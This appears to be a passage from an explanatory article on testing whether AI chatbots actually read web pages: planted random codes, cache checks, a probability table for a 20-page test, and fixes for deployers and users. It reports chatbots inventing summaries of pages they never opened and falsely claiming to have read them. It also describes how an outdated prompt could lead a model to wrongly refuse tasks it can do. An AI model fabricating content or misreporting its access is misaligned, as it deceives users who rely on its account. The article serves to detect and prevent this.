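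The next check is to ask for a detail that the URL can't reveal. For the bike-lane article, that could be the vote count or the name of the second person quoted. An open question works better than "Was the vote close?", which is too easy to guess. A correct answer shows that the model got the information somewhere, but it may have come from other coverage. The check works best when only one page contains the detail and the page is newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

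Willison suggested another check for people who still believed that ChatGPT could open links. They could take a URL that it seemed to have read, add some words to it, confirm in a browser that the new URL does not lead to a real page, and ask ChatGPT to summarize it. The browser step is needed because many sites identify an article by a number in its URL and ignore the title words, so the altered link may still open the original.

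If the model summarizes the dead link as if it had read it, it has fabricated that summary, but this doesn't prove that it fabricated the earlier one. It may have opened the real page and then failed to report an error at the altered address. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may have received a "not found" error or may have judged the address implausible, as ChatGPT did with Willison's link about pandas. The check is more reliable in a new conversation, since a model that has just read the real article can reuse its text.

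The strongest check is to publish a page containing a random phrase that exists nowhere else, much as WIRED's reporters did with their one-sentence site. The phrase must not appear in the URL, the page's title or the question. If the model repeats the phrase, it has received text from the page. If it invents a phrase, it has fabricated at least that part of the page.

If a chatbot repeats a planted phrase, that does not prove it opened the page just then. In 2023, Bing executive Mikhail Parakhin confirmed that Bing's chatbot used the latest copy in its search index and made "No live HTTP requests", so it could have repeated a planted phrase without leaving a new entry in the server log. For the same reason, an empty log alone would not have proved that Perplexity lacked WIRED's text, but the invented story about Amelia made it much more likely.

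The tester can check for a cached copy by waiting until the model gives the right phrase, replacing the phrase on the page, and asking again in a new conversation. The old phrase would indicate a stored copy, and the new one would show that the product had retrieved the page since the change. A product that relies on an index may fail on a page only minutes old and succeed a week later, so one failure doesn't rule out access to other pages.

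### A small test with 20 planted pages

A test with a single page can fail for reasons specific to that page, so it is better to use several. Suppose a tester publishes 20 pages, each containing a random four-digit code that its URL doesn't reveal. The tester sends each URL in a new conversation and asks for the code.

The chance of guessing one code is 1 in 10,000. If a model guesses every time, its chance of getting exactly *k* codes right is

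P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.0001ᵏ × 0.9999²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pages out of 20. The chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%. A single correct code is therefore already good evidence that the page text reached the model, and two would be hard to explain as luck.

The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of similar pages whose text the product can supply to the model. The interval assumes that the pages succeed or fail independently and that a model that receives the text copies the code correctly.

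| Correct codes | Chance of this result from guessing alone | Share of similar pages with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0–17% |
| 12 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 36–81% |
| 20 | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 83–100% |

Guessing would nearly always score 0, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that the product has no web access. A product that could read 17% of such pages would still miss all 20 about 2.5% of the time. One fault could also affect every page. If all 20 are on a site whose robots.txt bars the product's browser, they amount to little more than one test, and the interval is too narrow.

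A model that gives 12 of the 20 codes correctly can't have guessed them, so it must have had text from those 12 pages. The score doesn't mean that it had 60% of each page. The tester should then look for a pattern in the other eight, which may be the newest pages or the ones that need JavaScript.

A score of 20 shows that the product can reliably obtain pages of this kind, either live or from stored copies. It doesn't show whether the product can obtain articles from newspapers with paywalls, or whether the model would summarize a long article accurately.

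The wrong answers matter as much as the correct ones because they show whether a product discloses its limits. Two products that can each open only 12 of 20 pages might both give 12 correct codes, but the first might report that it couldn't open the remaining eight pages, while the second might invent codes for them.

The tester can use the same pages to measure what the model's word is worth, by asking each time whether it read the page. Let *a* be the share of pages that reached the model, *t* the share of those pages that it claims to have read, and *f* the share of the missing pages that it claims to have read. The chance that a claim to have read a page is true is then

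P(read | claims to have read) = at / (at + (1 − a)f).

With 12 of 20 pages read, *a* is 0.6. If the model claims to have read all 20, *t* and *f* are both 1, and its claim is true 60% of the time. This equals the share of pages it received, so asking adds no information. If it claims to have read every page it received but only 10% of the missing ones, its claim is true about 94% of the time. The question's usefulness therefore depends on the product, and users can't tell how useful it is with theirs until someone measures it.

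### What deployers can do

A company that builds a product on a language model knows which tools it has connected, so it can state this in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In March 2024, Anthropic added a sentence to Claude's system prompt that began, "It cannot open URLs, links, or videos". Willison (2024) quotes it from Alex Albert of Anthropic, who explained that the company wanted to stop Claude from thinking it could open URLs. If a user seemed to expect Claude to do so, it was to explain the limitation and ask them to paste in the text or image.

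The sentence gives the model an alternative to inventing content, and it also suggests that the model used to invent it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, observes that a system prompt is often a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to.

Such a sentence goes out of date when the product changes. Claude can now open links in chats with web search on, so the 2024 wording would be false there and could make Claude refuse a request it could carry out. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically revises its prompts and uses different ones in different chats. It now publishes one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off.

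In 2024 Anthropic was trying to stop Claude from claiming access it didn't have, and by 2026 it also had to stop Claude from wrongly denying access. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site that collects programming news, the prompt that accompanied Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 has Claude search for deferred tools before claiming that it lacks an ability. The software leaves the descriptions of these tools out of the context until the model looks for them.

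Anthropic's updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, so developers who build on it must write their own. The safest way is to have software generate the statement about tools from the list of connected tools, so that the two always match.

Encouraging models to be honest in general may help too. Anthropic's alignment researchers tested ways to make models more truthful, using models that generated statements they believed to be false. Prompts that encouraged honesty were among the best techniques, along with training on general examples that discourage deception. But honesty is of limited use if the software labels a useless page as the article.

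Developers can therefore make errors explicit. A model that receives an empty result has to infer what happened, but it has much less to guess about if the result reads "The fetch failed and no article text is available." The software should also check for fetches that fail without returning an error. In *When The Oracle Lies*, such a check might have detected the interstitial page before ChatGPT wrote about a film.

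The interface can also show users what the software fetched, without relying on the model to report it. A useful notice would give the address, the time of retrieval, the number of words and the opening lines of the text. If a 2,000-word essay arrives as 40 words, its author will notice. When a fetch fails, the product can display the failure next to the reply, so the user learns of it even if the model doesn't mention it. Developers can also block the summary when this happens, but then users lose honest answers based on search results or on what the model learned in training.

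### Pasting the text

For a user with one article to summarize, the simplest remedy is to copy the text into the message, so that the model doesn't need to fetch the page. *When The Oracle Lies* reports that this worked after two failed attempts with the link. The user should check that the copied text is complete, because a paywall or a "read more" button can cut it off, and copying usually leaves out charts and images.

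Pasting is less reliable with very long texts. Every model has a maximum context length, and an app may reject text that exceeds it, shorten it, or drop earlier parts of the conversation to make room. If a user uploads a file instead, software has to extract the text first. It may lose comments, as perhaps happened with the Word document, and it can fail on scanned pages. Some apps search a long file for relevant passages and give the model only those, which may be enough to answer a question about one clause of a contract but not to summarize the whole contract.

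A user can test for these problems with a smaller version of the planted page. Before uploading a long report, they can add a different random code near the beginning, in the middle and at the end, then ask the model for all three. If the last code is missing from the answer, the end of the file may not have reached the model, and the user can send the report in shorter parts. Three correct codes show that text from those places reached the model, but an app that searches the file could find the codes without giving the model everything between them.
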